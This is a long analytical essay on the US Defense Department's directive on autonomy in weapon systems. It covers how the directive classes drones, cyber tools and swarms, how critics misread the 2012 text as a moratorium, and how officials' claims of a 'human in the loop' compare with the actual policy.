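Later V2Us have been found both with and without a modem. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, said in September 2025 that at least three had no modem on board. He concluded that the drone now navigated and attacked entirely by itself, according to Mezha's *Enemy AI drone V2U now able to operate completely without communication*. In early 2026 he described another with a Chinese modem, as reported in Militarnyi's *Russian V2U Drone Equipped with Chinese Mesh Modem to Increase Efficiency*. A missing modem shows that nobody could intervene after launch, but it does not show that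 the software chose the target, because the drone could also have been flying to stored coordinates.

The evidence that V2Us attack people comes mainly from Beskrestnov. He reported that in May 2025 seven of them struck the village of Velykyi Burluk after apparently detecting vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market. Long War Journal does not assume that the targets were civilian or that the drones identified them autonomously. If both are true, the software may be unable to tell civilians from soldiers, or Russia may have programmed it to target civilian vehicles because both armies use them.

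General assessments are more sceptical about autonomy at the front. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* finds that drones with machine learning still need an operator for tasks such as identifying a target, and generally need some communication. The Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* finds that AI-enabled systems in Ukraine typically do not find, select and engage targets entirely by themselves. Neither rules out exceptions, and Beskrestnov said in July 2026 that autonomous target selection was in the early stages of combat testing on both sides, according to Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*.

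There is a similar dispute about the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone. A 2021 UN report linked it to attacks on retreating forces in Libya without a data connection to an operator, and some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously. Its maker, STM, disputes that and says a human operator carries out its precision strikes.

If a US drone worked as Beskrestnov describes, it would be an unsupervised autonomous weapon that selects people, so it would need senior review. The directive does not require a radio link, so the lack of one would not disqualify the drone. The reviewers would have to verify that its design accounted for risks to people who are not targets, and a drone that mistakes shoppers for soldiers ought to fail. Someone who mistakes the directive for a ban might therefore correctly predict that this drone would be rejected, but for the wrong reason, because a drone that passed its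 tests and legal review could win approval.

The directive sets out how officials can authorise offensive, fully autonomous weapons, but does not record whether they have done so. Just Security nevertheless thinks that, on a natural reading of the directive, the US military does not currently authorise any such weapon. It also usefully notes that it knows of no reports to the contrary.

### Cyber tools

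Section 1.1.b.(1) excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". A program that spreads through an enemy's networks and chooses which computers to disable therefore has no class under the directive and is not subject to its senior review or its human-judgment standard. The law of war and other rules on military cyber operations still apply.

The directive places no limits on software that attacks by itself. The belief that the Pentagon requires human approval of every attack is therefore further from the truth for this weapon than for the other five.

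The directive covers a drone that finds enemy radars and jams them, although the drone may be exempt from senior review because it uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force. The directive probably does not cover a program that breaks into the same radars' computers and switches them off, even though the effect on the enemy could be much the same. It excludes cyberspace capabilities, but its glossary does not define them, so the program's status is uncertain.

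### When the formation scatters

Just Security's example of a drone swarm chasing a scattered tank formation is hard to classify if the drones hunt only the original tanks, because the glossary does not limit how far apart the members of a "specific target group" may be or how long an operator's selection lasts. The glossary does exclude whole types of target from that term, so drones that attack every tank they meet are selecting targets themselves.

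The missing limits matter because a tank driving at 30 kilometres an hour covers ten kilometres in the twenty minutes between reconnaissance and launch. The tanks could therefore be anywhere within a circle of more than 300 square kilometres, which could also contain other tanks or civilian vehicles that the software mistakes for tanks.

The definition can be read to mean that the operator selected particular vehicles. The drones may then pursue the ten tanks after they scatter, if the drones can distinguish those tanks from others. They could do that if a reconnaissance drone had followed each tank since the operator's decision, but not if they recognise only the model.

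The operator may instead have selected the formation as a whole. The glossary's examples are a flight of aircraft, a formation of tanks and a flotilla of vessels, all of which normally move together. On this reading, once the tanks disperse, the selected target no longer exists and someone must choose again. Just Security leans this way, saying that pursuing the tanks individually would arguably break the chain of human judgment even if the drones stayed inside a set area.

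Treating the group as particular vehicles fits the wording somewhat better, since the definition requires only a "discrete group" and offers the formations as examples. But this reading should come with a condition. Crews that launch fire-and-forget missiles must try to keep other targets out of the seeker's view. If the same condition applied to the swarm, the drones could keep hunting in a desert that held only one tank company, but not along a front with several battalions. This is an inference from a rule about missile seekers, and the Pentagon might refuse to extend it to drones that may search for many minutes.

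A service has to answer this question before it builds the drones. If it decides that scattered tanks still count as selected, it can record the drones as semi-autonomous and avoid senior review. If it decides they don't, and wants the drones to keep pursuing them, it must submit the drones for that review. The service that wants the weapon therefore makes the first judgment about an unclear term, and the working group advises it only when asked. A cautious service could avoid the problem by having the drones report that the formation has scattered and wait for the operator to select individual tanks. Drones with no link to the operator would have to break off the attack.

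Just Security also warns that it would be unclear whether the commander who approved the original attack was responsible if the swarm broke the law of war while hunting scattered tanks. The answer cannot depend entirely on the weapon's class, because the commander has the same duty to take care and follow the law whichever class it falls in. The directive does not address how a court would apportion blame.

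### Able to act alone, used with approval

Anduril's other statements about its Altius drones also point to two different classes. In October 2022 the company called the platform "autonomous" and said it had demonstrated "autonomous coordinated strike" and target recognition, according to Aviation Week's *Anduril Introduces Loitering Munition Warheads For Altius Drones*. In 2024 it put more emphasis on the operator, telling The War Zone for *Our First Look At The ALTIUS-700M Loitering Munition Obliterating A Target* that a human keeps "custody of key decisions", including the order to strike once the system has identified a target. The onboard software then flies the final attack.

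The company also described a 2023 demonstration in which one soldier controlled two of the drones, one carrying sensors and the other a warhead. The drones searched for signals and found a surface-to-air missile site. The soldier then marked the site as hostile and authorised the strike.

If Anduril's account is accurate, the Altius was working as a semi-autonomous weapon in that demonstration. The soldier decided to attack the site, so it does not matter that software found it. A version that could also attack without the soldier's decision would still not need senior review if the Pentagon did not intend to use that mode.

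Relying on intention makes sense because many homing missiles can hit something nobody selected if the crew launches them carelessly. A test based only on what a weapon can do might therefore send much of the existing arsenal to senior review. But nobody can see an intention by inspecting a drone. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN argue that moving from operator approval to full autonomy is no longer a technical problem, because existing hardware and software can do every step. They also argue that large numbers of cheap drones would make up for software that errs a quarter of the time. An army under heavy jamming might be tempted to accept that trade-off.

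Commanders need specific approval to switch on such a mode, but the directive does not explicitly require engineers to lock or remove it. Officials also do not have to publish the record of their decision that a weapon is exempt, so outsiders may have to rely on the manufacturer's account of how a drone like the Altius works in service.

The manufacturer's wording can also be confusing. In Aerospace America's *Anduril Industries Talks Autonomy, Fury's History-Making Flight and What Comes Next*, a company official discussing its uncrewed fighter promises "a human on the loop" who can "make final decisions on which targets to engage". A person who must make that decision is usually said to be *in* the loop. The company's description of another drone, the Bolt-M, is more useful because it specifies the decisions. According to The War Zone's *Inside Anduril's Bolt-M Kamikaze Drone Program*, Anduril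 wants the operator to decide where to look, what to follow, how to engage and when to strike.

The directive does not require the human approval step in these designs, but Anduril and its customers can choose to keep it. Because the drones wait for an operator, people can easily believe that the Pentagon requires approval. A military service could ask to field the same drone without the approval step by submitting it to senior review.

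### Retraining the radar hunter

Suppose senior officials have approved a US version of the radar hunter, which uses a machine-learning model to recognise enemy radars. After the weapon has been in service for a few months, its engineers retrain the model on new recordings. Whether this triggers a new review depends on how much the retrained weapon differs from the one the officials approved.

If the recordings show the same radars operating on new frequencies, retraining the model on them probably would not require new approval from senior officials. The directive requires that engineers be able to reprogram a weapon rapidly, which would make little sense if senior officials had to approve each update twice. The engineers would still have to test the retrained model. If the update added a new operating state, such as circling over a radar that has stopped transmitting, they would have to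 test the weapon's behaviour in that state too.

A new review becomes likely if the retraining adds new kinds of target, such as ships' radars when the officials approved only those of land-based air defences. Moving the munition close to a city could also require one, because airports there might use radars the model wasn't trained on. Even an update for the original radars could require review if the enemy had introduced decoys very different from the countermeasures the officials expected.

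The directive also lists changes to a weapon's algorithms, which arguably include any retraining, as a possible trigger for a new review, but the change must be substantial enough to put the weapon outside the earlier approval. The wording of that approval therefore matters. If officials approved attacks on five named models of radar, adding a sixth could exceed the approval, while approval to attack "air-defence radars" might cover the sixth without another review. The rule is stricter for a radar hunter that never went through senior review, perhaps because it entered service before 2012. Under section 4.1.b, a modified version would need review unless it fitted an exemption, even if the modification was not substantial.

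Frequent updates make the comparison harder. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*, an official on the Air Force's uncrewed combat aircraft programme says that its software architecture allows changes "very quickly" and describes a programme meant to respond to operators every day. Fifty small updates to a radar hunter could add up to a large change even if none was substantial alone. Under the directive, a modified weapon is compared with the version that officials approved, so the fifty updates count together. The service is responsible for resubmitting the weapon, so it has to notice when the combined changes have taken the weapon outside its approval.

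## The 2012 text read as a moratorium

The directive's first readers misunderstood its senior review requirement more often than any other part. In April 2013 Human Rights Watch and a UN investigator each described the new policy as a kind of moratorium. Later that year Mark Gubrud, who also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons, argued that the Pentagon had cleared the way for them.

The Pentagon convened a group in the spring of 2011 to write the directive, as Gubrud recounts in ICRAC's *US killer robot policy*. The drafters could therefore hardly have been answering *Losing Humanity*, a report that Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published on 19 November 2012. The directive looked like a reply to campaigners because the report called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons before anyone built them, and Ashton Carter signed the directive two days after it was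 published.

Some of the press read the directive as a promise that a human would always decide when a robot kills. Gubrud (2015) cites a Wired headline to that effect. Other accounts at the time were more accurate. Within about a week, the Federation of American Scientists reported that the department had set a policy "for the development and use of autonomous weapons systems". On the blog Duck of Minerva, the political scientist Charli Carpenter found "more ambiguity and flexibility than structure" in the text and pointed out that senior officials could override its limits.

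### What Human Rights Watch and Heyns wrote

Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), written with the Harvard clinic, says that the directive does not create the pre-emptive ban the two groups wanted, but calls it "in effect a moratorium on fully autonomous weapons with the possibility for certain waivers". The review later uses the word "ban" for the Pentagon's prohibition on fully autonomous systems using lethal force, which it describes as temporary and subject to waiver.

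The review also credits the directive with recognising a "basic requirement" that a human be "in the loop" for decisions to use lethal force. The directive's text contains no such requirement.

In its press release about the review, Human Rights Watch (2013) described the policy as, "in effect", "the world's first moratorium on lethal fully autonomous weapons", but warned in the next paragraph of "significant loopholes". Steve Goose, who directed the group's arms division, added that the policy "clearly leaves the door open" to acquiring such weapons. Later critics have tended to quote the moratorium phrase without these qualifications.

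Christof Heyns, a UN Special Rapporteur, had used the word a few days earlier. In his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns, 2013), dated 9 April, he told the Human Rights Council that the United States was "imposing a form of moratorium". He then explained what he meant: the directive "bans the development and fielding of LARs unless certain procedures are followed". (LARs are "lethal autonomous robotics", his term for lethal autonomous weapons.) That is close to an accurate summary of the senior review, though "bans" is misleading if read without the condition that follows it.

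Heyns used "moratorium" more strictly in his own recommendations. He asked every state to halt at least the testing, production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use of these weapons until there was an internationally agreed framework. His proposal included no procedure for a state to go ahead in the meantime. The directive is much less restrictive, which is presumably why he called it only "a form of" moratorium. He also had a reason to describe it generously, since he hoped the American example would help build support for moratoria in other countries.

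### Gubrud's counter-reading

Gubrud had been proposing a ban since 1988, according to his 2015 post in The New Atlantis, and ICRAC, the group he was writing for, also campaigned for one. ICRAC posted his first comment on the directive six days after Carter signed it. At first glance he saw "a stony rejection" of the call for a ban. On a closer look he also saw some caution about machines that target people, and he summed up the policy as letting machines target machines and men target men. But the Pentagon had written separate guidelines for approving lethal autonomous weapons, which suggested to him that approval "would not be extraordinary".

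By September 2013 his reading was much less balanced. In his article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which ICRAC reproduces, he concluded that the message of the policy was "full speed ahead". A Pentagon spokesman had told him that it was "not a moratorium on anything". He thought the directive, which set out a procedure for approving autonomous weapons, overrode a long resistance within the military. He described a 2003 meeting at which Navy and Pentagon lawyers objected to such weapons because they did not think a robot could tell civilians from combatants, and so did not expect they could ever approve one.

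The ethicist Wendell Wallach also doubted that the Pentagon had set out to restrain itself. In IEET's *Terminating the Terminator* (January 2013), he saw the directive as a plea to civilians not to regulate the military's use of autonomous weapons.

### The clauses behind each reading

Human Rights Watch relied mainly on paragraph 4.c.(3) of the 2012 text, under which autonomous weapons "may be used" to apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. It inferred that they could not be used for anything else. On that view, paragraph 4.d, which let three senior officials approve weapons outside the listed categories, was a way to waive the prohibition.

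The opening words of paragraph 4.c, which Human Rights Watch does not discuss in its review, count against reading the directive as a moratorium. They provide that the Pentagon will consider the listed weapons for approval under its ordinary procurement rules. Paragraph 4.d then gives the procedure for the rest. Together, the two paragraphs sort weapons by who must approve them.

Suppose that in 2014 the Army had asked to develop the radar hunter, and that the plans met every requirement in Enclosure 3, the part of the 2012 text that guides reviewers. A moratorium would have forced officials to refuse or make an exception, but the directive let them approve the weapon by applying the policy as written. They could still have refused, since their task was to "review and consider for approval". But the Army would not have had to show that its case was exceptional, because the requirements are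 about human judgment, testing, safeguards, training and law. Urgent military need comes up only in a separate clause that lets the deputy secretary waive them.

Human Rights Watch called that clause a "loophole within this loophole", which would be accurate if paragraph 4.d were already an exception to a ban. The clause makes more sense as a shortcut through an approval process. It is also hard to reconcile with a strict moratorium, because the moratorium could be lifted in an emergency, when the military would most want the weapons. Human Rights Watch was right to worry about the clause but overstated its effect on testing, because the general testing rules in Enclosure 2 would still apply.

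The original directive was set to expire on 21 November 2022, which made the policy look even more like a temporary halt. Human Rights Watch concluded that the "ban" would last ten years at most unless the Pentagon renewed it.

The expiry clause was boilerplate. The Department of Defense's *General changes to all standards*, a guide to formatting its policy documents, gives the same wording with a blank for the date. An unrelated department instruction that took effect in September 2012 also has the clause, with an expiry date in September 2022. Gubrud's spokesman confirmed that the ten-year period was routine. If the directive had expired, the review would have lapsed along with everything else in it, including the rule that designers must leave room for human judgment. The department's amended version of May 2017 no longer contains the clause, and the department described its changes as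 administrative, which would be a strange way to describe removing a moratorium's end date.

Gubrud's reading of what the text permits was the better one, but he overstated how far the directive encourages autonomous weapons. He wrote that it "fully supports developing, testing, and using the technology, without delay", and in 2015 that it instructs the Pentagon to develop, acquire and use such weapons. Some clauses do imply that the weapons were coming. Enclosure 4 makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing research priorities for autonomy in weapons, and directs combatant commanders to include autonomous weapons in their mission planning. But these clauses also cover semi-autonomous missiles and the defensive guns that navies had used for decades. The directive does not order anyone to build a lethal autonomous weapon, and anyone who wanted to would need the approval of three senior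 officials twice.

Gubrud was more persuasive about semi-autonomous weapons, which did not need senior review. His main example was the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, which Lockheed Martin was developing for deployment in 2018. By his account, largely based on a company video, the missile could steer around unexpected threats, search for an enemy fleet, pick out one ship and plan its final approach, all without contact with a person. The Pentagon confirmed to a New York Times reporter that it classed the missile as semi-autonomous.

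That classification could be correct if an operator had selected the fleet, because the 2012 text allowed a semi-autonomous weapon to engage a "specific target group", a term it did not define. Gubrud asked whether an operator could specify a group by type, location or behaviour, and whether the answers would become more permissive as the technology improved. Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, who did not share his view of the policy, replied that people had used homing weapons since the Second World War, and that the important question was whether a human had decided which targets to attack. That is a reasonable test, but in 2015 it was hard to apply to a missile that searched for ships over a wide area. The 2023 definition excludes whole types of target, which answers part of Gubrud's question.

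Gubrud also argued in The New Atlantis that so many people mistook the directive for a moratorium because supporters of autonomous weapons had "cleverly constructed" it to draw attention to futuristic machines and away from weapons already in development. The distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons may have had that effect, but there is little evidence that anyone intended it. A department trying to pass its policy off as a moratorium would not have had a spokesman deny it. The wording also confused people inside the Pentagon, whom its drafters had no reason to mislead.

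### The campaign against killer robots

The press release that called the directive a moratorium also announced the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that would launch in London on 23 April 2013 with Human Rights Watch as its first coordinator. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University, argues in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that people took the directive's expiry date to mean the Pentagon was merely stalling, and that this misinterpretation contributed "in part" to the coalition's formation.

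The misreading can have played only a small part. Human Rights Watch had called for a ban in *Losing Humanity* before the directive existed, mainly because it thought autonomous weapons could not follow the laws of war and would leave nobody accountable for unlawful killings. Kahn does not cite anyone who joined the coalition because of the directive. But the misreading did give the campaign an argument. If the United States had already stopped for ten years, other states could reasonably be asked to stop too, and a treaty would keep it from starting again. Goose made roughly this case when he warned that the United States might not stick to its policy if other countries developed the weapons.

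The coalition did not depend on that argument. Its website lists Gubrud's article in the Stop Killer Robots library under the heading *US killer robot policy*. A campaigner who accepted his reading would have had at least as much reason to want a treaty as one who rejected it.

Kahn's correction goes too far in saying that the 2012 policy "did not place any restrictions on development nor use". Paragraph 4.d was a restriction, since it required senior approval before a service could begin formal development of a lethal autonomous weapon outside the exemptions.

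### A barrier inside the Pentagon

Some Pentagon leaders made much the same mistake as the campaigners, but they regretted the supposed barrier. According to Kahn, the scope and purpose of the review were unclear, and some leaders treated it as a "de-facto bureaucratic barricade" to developing autonomous systems. Carter seems to have wanted nearly the opposite. Before he signed the directive, he commissioned a report from the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, and in 2012 the board complained of "material obstacles" within the department to accepting autonomy, as Gubrud notes.

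Gregory Allen gives the clearest example in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022). An Army colonel responsible for counter-drone technology believed that policy forbade him to use autonomy for a purpose that the directive allowed and exempted from senior review. If he acted on that belief, the misreading held back a defensive weapon.

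The procedure was hard to follow even for officials who understood that the directive was not a ban. The 2012 text did not explain how to start a review, and it still named the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition, Technology, and Logistics as one of its three reviewers after the department had split that post in two. The Congressional Research Service's summaries of the policy say only that "either" of the two successors would have to approve a weapon. In December 2020 the Congressional Research Service (2020) said that the department was reportedly preparing a handbook to guide senior leaders through the review, and it repeated this in November 2022, ten years after Carter signed the directive.

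Gubrud wrote that the review's requirements were "not much more stringent" than those for any other weapon, while Allen counted eleven of them and called the process "incredibly rigorous". Both are partly right. A service would have to meet most of the requirements anyway, such as testing, training and legal review, but few weapons programmes must also convince the country's highest-ranking officer and two under secretaries. A programme manager could easily decide to avoid the review by having a human approve each shot.

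### The first decade of reviews

All the public evidence suggests that no weapon went through the review between 2012 and 2022. In March 2019 the Congressional Research Service said that the United States was not developing lethal autonomous weapons and that "therefore" no system had been reviewed. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense much the same that year, and the Service repeated the point in the 2020 edition of its report. By November 2022 it was more guarded, writing that the United States was "not currently known to be developing" such weapons and that no system was "known" to have been reviewed. Allen wrote in 2022 that no part of the department "has even tried".

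The more guarded wording may reflect caution about secret programmes, but it is not evidence that one existed. The Pentagon did not publish a list of reviews, so outsiders could not have ruled out a classified review or a waiver. Autonomous weapons could also exist without being reviewed. Ships' defensive guns met the directive's definition but were exempt from review, while the anti-ship missile was not reviewed because the Pentagon classed it as semi-autonomous.

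Allen treats the lack of attempts as perhaps the best proof that the review was rigorous. It is weak proof, because the review could have deterred proposals only if someone wanted to make them. The Congressional Research Service has a simpler explanation: nobody was developing the weapons. Both could be true, since a department that believed the weapons were forbidden would have had little reason to develop them.

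This record is the best argument for reading the 2012 text as a moratorium. Human Rights Watch said that the United States had stopped "in effect", and for ten years no lethal autonomous weapon outside the exemptions is known to have entered service. That description predicted events better than "full speed ahead" did. Even Gubrud conceded that, in theory, such weapons would be blocked for as long as the three officials withheld their signatures.

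But the directive probably did not cause most of the restraint, which had begun years earlier. The Pentagon's lawyers were objecting to autonomous weapons in 2003. In 2005 the military cancelled the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, a small missile meant to search a battlefield for targets such as tanks, amid doubts about whether it was reliable, controllable and legal. Heyns himself noted that governments able to build such weapons had said they did not plan to use them, but warned that militaries often abandon such intentions once a technology offers an advantage.

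At any time in those ten years, three officials could have approved a lethal autonomous weapon without having to change the directive or announce the approval. Someone who mistook the Pentagon's practice for a moratorium would have expected it to change or cancel the directive before fielding such a weapon.

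## Officials who say a human must always be in the loop

Campaigners in 2013 mostly mistook the directive for a temporary ban. Pentagon officials have more often made a different mistake in public, saying that policy requires a person to approve each use of a weapon. The Providence essay on the AMRAAM missile says that by November 2024 its writer had "lost count" of the panels and conferences where a Defense Department official had reassured a worried audience with this claim.

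Officials who say there is always a human in the loop may be stating a rule, in which case they should be able to name the document it is in. They may be describing current military practice, which can exist without a rule and change without a new one. Or they may be offering reassurance, a promise or prediction that holds only as long as the people in charge keep to it.

Ashton Carter, who signed the 2012 text, later gave a fairly clear example of reassurance. As defence secretary, he said he was "certain our public will insist on a human being involved" when the military uses force, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. He was predicting public opinion, and he could be right whatever the directive requires.

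### Two officers, one policy

In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who oversaw requirements at the Pentagon's joint office for countering small drones, told a teleconference that the military did not "have the authority to have a human out of the loop". He was discussing how to shoot down swarms of hundreds or thousands of drones, and said "existing Department of Defense policy" required a person to authorise the engagement at some point. ASDNews' *DOD Official Discusses Unmanned Aircraft Systems, Human Decision-Making, AI* (2021), a reprint of the Pentagon's news release, reports his remarks.

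Less than three months later, General John "Mike" Murray described the policy on drones quite differently. Murray, a four-star general, led Army Futures Command, which develops the Army's future weapons and concepts. On 22 April 2021 he spoke at an event on the law of future war, which Inside Defense reports his command held with West Point's Lieber Institute. AUSA's *Race for Speed is A New Army Priority* reports that he told the audience that commanders who could sense, understand and decide before their opponents would have a significant advantage.

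Murray asked his listeners to imagine a hundred or more drones flying low towards US forces and jamming their sensors. He asked whether a person could make a hundred separate decisions to fire, and whether a human in the loop was even necessary when the target was an unmanned machine. He pointed out that the military already let machines open fire in similar cases. The C-RAM gun system, which protected bases in Iraq and Afghanistan from rockets and mortar shells, fires when radar detects a target, and crews can set Patriot missile batteries to engage automatically. In the longer quotation in Asia Times, he called the matter "open for debate" but said he believed that humans would not be able to keep up in some cases.

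He was stricter about people. "If you're talking about a lethal effect against another human", he said, a human had to be in the decision-making process. He thought this line was "well within our current policies". Breaking Defense's *Artificial Intelligence, Lawyers And Laws Of War* (2021) quotes the remark and adds, in the reporter's own words, that this is official Defense Department policy.

Murray was right about the drones. The 2012 text exempted supervised defences of this kind even from senior review. Pelini was wrong to attribute his rule to department policy, but the news release also states, outside the quotation, that "rules of engagement still require a human in the loop". Rules of engagement are orders to particular forces, and commanders can make them stricter than the directive. If Pelini's office was working under such an order, he described his authority correctly and was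 wrong only about the source of the limit. Outsiders can seldom check this, because the military usually keeps detailed rules of engagement secret. C-RAM suggests that no such order applied to every defensive weapon.

### Allen's correction

Gregory Allen quoted both officers in his 2022 CSIS commentary. He wrote that Pelini "is simply wrong" because the requirement does not appear in the directive "nor any other DOD policy". He also rejected the claim in Breaking Defense that a human decision-maker was official policy, writing "It is not." The directive sets out how to approve weapons that select their own targets, so it could hardly also require a person to select every target.

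Allen was more cautious about Murray, writing that misconceptions "appear to extend" to officers of his rank. That caution was sensible because the directive sets minimum requirements and a general is free to be stricter, so a line "well within" the policy may simply be one it allows. Murray's line also follows the exemptions fairly closely, since no autonomous weapon that selected people as targets was exempt from senior review. A general might reasonably have treated such weapons as off limits in practice.

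On that reading, Breaking Defense made the clear error by turning Murray's personal position into a departmental rule. The article is better supported as a description of practice. In the Army's Project Convergence exercises in autumn 2020, software found possible targets in satellite images and sent the data to artillery batteries in tens of seconds instead of tens of minutes, but a person approved each computer-generated order before it went to the guns. Murray kept that step even though he believed software recognised vehicles better than gunners did. He said the Army had once considered a tank gunner ready for battle at 80 per cent accuracy on flash cards. Algorithms in its experiments were reaching about 98.8 per cent, he said, but the algorithm "just makes a recommendation".

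Above all, Allen wanted the Pentagon to explain the policy better to the organisations that develop its technology. He suggested a handbook with a diagram showing which weapons need review. The 2023 version of the directive includes a flow chart.

### After the rewrite

Senior officers still described a rule that the new text did not contain. In June 2023, less than five months after the reissue, General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was asked about public concern over AI in an interview published by Michigan Public (2023). He said US policy was "to ensure that humans remain in the decision-making loop", unlike the policy of some "adversarial countries". Until that January, as chairman, he had been one of the three officials who could approve a lethal autonomous weapon, the kind of weapon his statement implied US policy ruled out.

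He may have meant only that a commander always decides to use force, which would be accurate, but journalists tended to report something more specific. Army Times (2024) paraphrased him as saying that policy "stipulates a human must always be involved and in charge" when robots use lethal munitions. Axios' *One-third of U.S. military could be robotic, Milley predicts* (2024) said that safeguards were in place and that "U.S. policy requires a human to pull the trigger". The same article quotes Milley, by then retired, as saying "I lean toward humans in the loop" and predicting that people would have to come to grips with the question. His stating this as a preference suggests that policy did not already require it.

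Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, was franker at a symposium his office organised. When The Washington Times (2024) asked him about accountability, he said someone would always answer for what the technology did, but he did not think it was "possible anymore" to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision.

### Horowitz on why the belief survives

Michael Horowitz's May 2025 article is the fullest attempt by a former insider to explain the confusion. He wrote it because the directive's 2023 rewrite "did not fully address" three myths: that the directive prohibits some or all autonomous weapons, that it requires a human in the loop when forces use weapons in combat, and that it regulates research, prototyping and experiments. He considers the second myth perhaps the most harmful.

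Horowitz distinguishes what the rules forbid from what developers can currently prove. Developers can more easily show that software can recognise enemy ships and aircraft than that it can judge whether a particular person is a combatant who may lawfully be attacked. A weapon designed to make that judgment might well fail its review for lack of evidence, but the same proposal could succeed once the technology improved.

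He then works through several weapons to show how a human can exercise judgment without being in the loop:

- The Phalanx gun normally fires under an operator's direct control. If more missiles arrive than one person can track, the operator switches it to an automatic mode. The commander who authorised its use and the operator who flipped the switch have both exercised judgment, although neither chose each missile.
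- A future air-to-air missile uses computer vision to find a target after launch, in an area where jamming has cut communications. The pilot cannot call it back. As with today's radar-guided missiles, a commander authorised force and a pilot fired, and the only difference is a smarter seeker.
- A later generation of the Air Force's uncrewed combat aircraft receives a mission to destroy enemy bombers. It identifies the bombers and launches missiles at them by itself, and the commander who ordered the mission is accountable for the result.
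- An autonomous tank would face so many kinds of target and terrain that Horowitz expects it to need close human oversight and a narrower mission, unless AI advances substantially.

The uncrewed aircraft is the furthest from what most people mean by a human in the loop. In the missile example a pilot fires the weapon, but nobody launches the aircraft's missiles at a particular bomber. Horowitz presents the aircraft as a harder case but still considers the commander's order sufficient. A reader could accept his account of the policy and reasonably think the policy allows too little human judgment.

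His answer on research is weaker. He writes that nothing in the directive regulates experimentation or prototyping, which is too broad for the same reason as his similar remark at the 2023 briefing.

Horowitz gives two main reasons why people still believe that a human must always be in the loop. First, senior leaders in a very large organisation sometimes say things that do not match official policy. He mentions an Air Force official who promised "meaningful human control", a phrase that campaigners use and the US government rejects. Second, "the loop" has more than one meaning. There is always a human in the loop of an operation, because someone approves the mission and sends the forces, but there may not be one in the loop for a single shot. An official can be talking about the mission while the audience is thinking of each shot.

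Both explanations are plausible, but the problem is probably less accidental than they suggest. The Providence essay, which makes a similar point about ambiguity, also acknowledges that the phrase appeals to officials who face an anxious public. "There will always be a human in the loop" is short and comforting, and officials who say it rarely have to correct it, while "appropriate levels of human judgment" prompts the listener to ask what level is appropriate.

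Horowitz worries that the myths harm the military. He argues that they create "imaginary — and then real" barriers, because people who fear bureaucratic trouble hold back from autonomy that the rules allow. A programme manager who wrongly believes that a person must approve every shot might design a drone that needs a constant radio link, which would make it useless when an enemy jams the link. Horowitz expects unreliable communications in any war in the Indo-Pacific, and he cites Ukraine as evidence that jamming can disable remotely piloted weapons.

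He does not name a programme that the myths delayed or weakened. Pelini comes closest to an example, since his job included setting requirements for drone defences, but his remarks do not show that his office rejected a design because of his belief. The myths could plausibly have delayed or weakened programmes, but nobody has publicly measured the effect.

Horowitz wants the Pentagon to tell the people it works with that its policy does not "prohibit or restrict autonomous weapon systems of any sort", only that some need an additional review. That statement goes too far, because a review that can end in refusal is a restriction. He also wants officials to talk about human responsibility for the use of force instead of a human in the loop. That would be more accurate, but it would tell a worried listener little about who chooses the targets, because the commander of his imaginary aircraft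 is responsible for every bomber it destroys, including those the commander never knew were there.

### Assurances during the Iran war

The promises became more frequent in 2026, when US forces used AI heavily in their war against Iran. On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of US forces in the Middle East, wrote on X that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) opens by quoting the post. In early April President Trump told Time magazine that a human would always make lethal decisions, according to Good Morning America. Neither man cited a rule, and both have the power to keep their promises or change their minds.

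Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth was more careful about the future when he testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee on 30 April. "There is a human in the loop on decisions that are made", he said, according to Bloomberg's *Hegseth Calls Amodei a ‘Lunatic’ and Defends Pentagon Use of AI*. When Senator Jacky Rosen pressed him, he said a human in the loop for lethal targeting was part of the "terms of service". She then asked whether there would always be one, and he did not answer directly, so his testimony supports a claim about current practice. He also said "We follow the law and humans make decisions", which could suggest that the law requires the human decision. But as Lyngaas explains in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, the law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting without explicitly limiting where they may use AI in the process.

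In Lyngaas's article for CNN, a Pentagon official attributed to the 2023 directive the position that an operator "has always been in the loop" whenever forces use autonomy. The directive contains no such statement. The claim is historically true only if the loop includes the moment when someone switches a weapon on, because a Phalanx in automatic mode selects which missiles to shoot. The official then correctly said that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for lawful use.

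Public accounts of the war support the narrower claim that people approved the strikes. Sources familiar with the operations told CNN that AI tools sifted data and flagged possible targets for commanders. The accounts give much less detail about how carefully people considered each target. In a sworn declaration described in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that AI helped the military use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours. That is roughly one target every three minutes on average. Many people worked at once, so the figure does not show how long anyone spent on a target, but the same technology also reduces the number of people involved. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that an Army corps using the Maven targeting software did with 20 people what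 had taken 2,000 in 2003. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting might outpace people's ability to check it.

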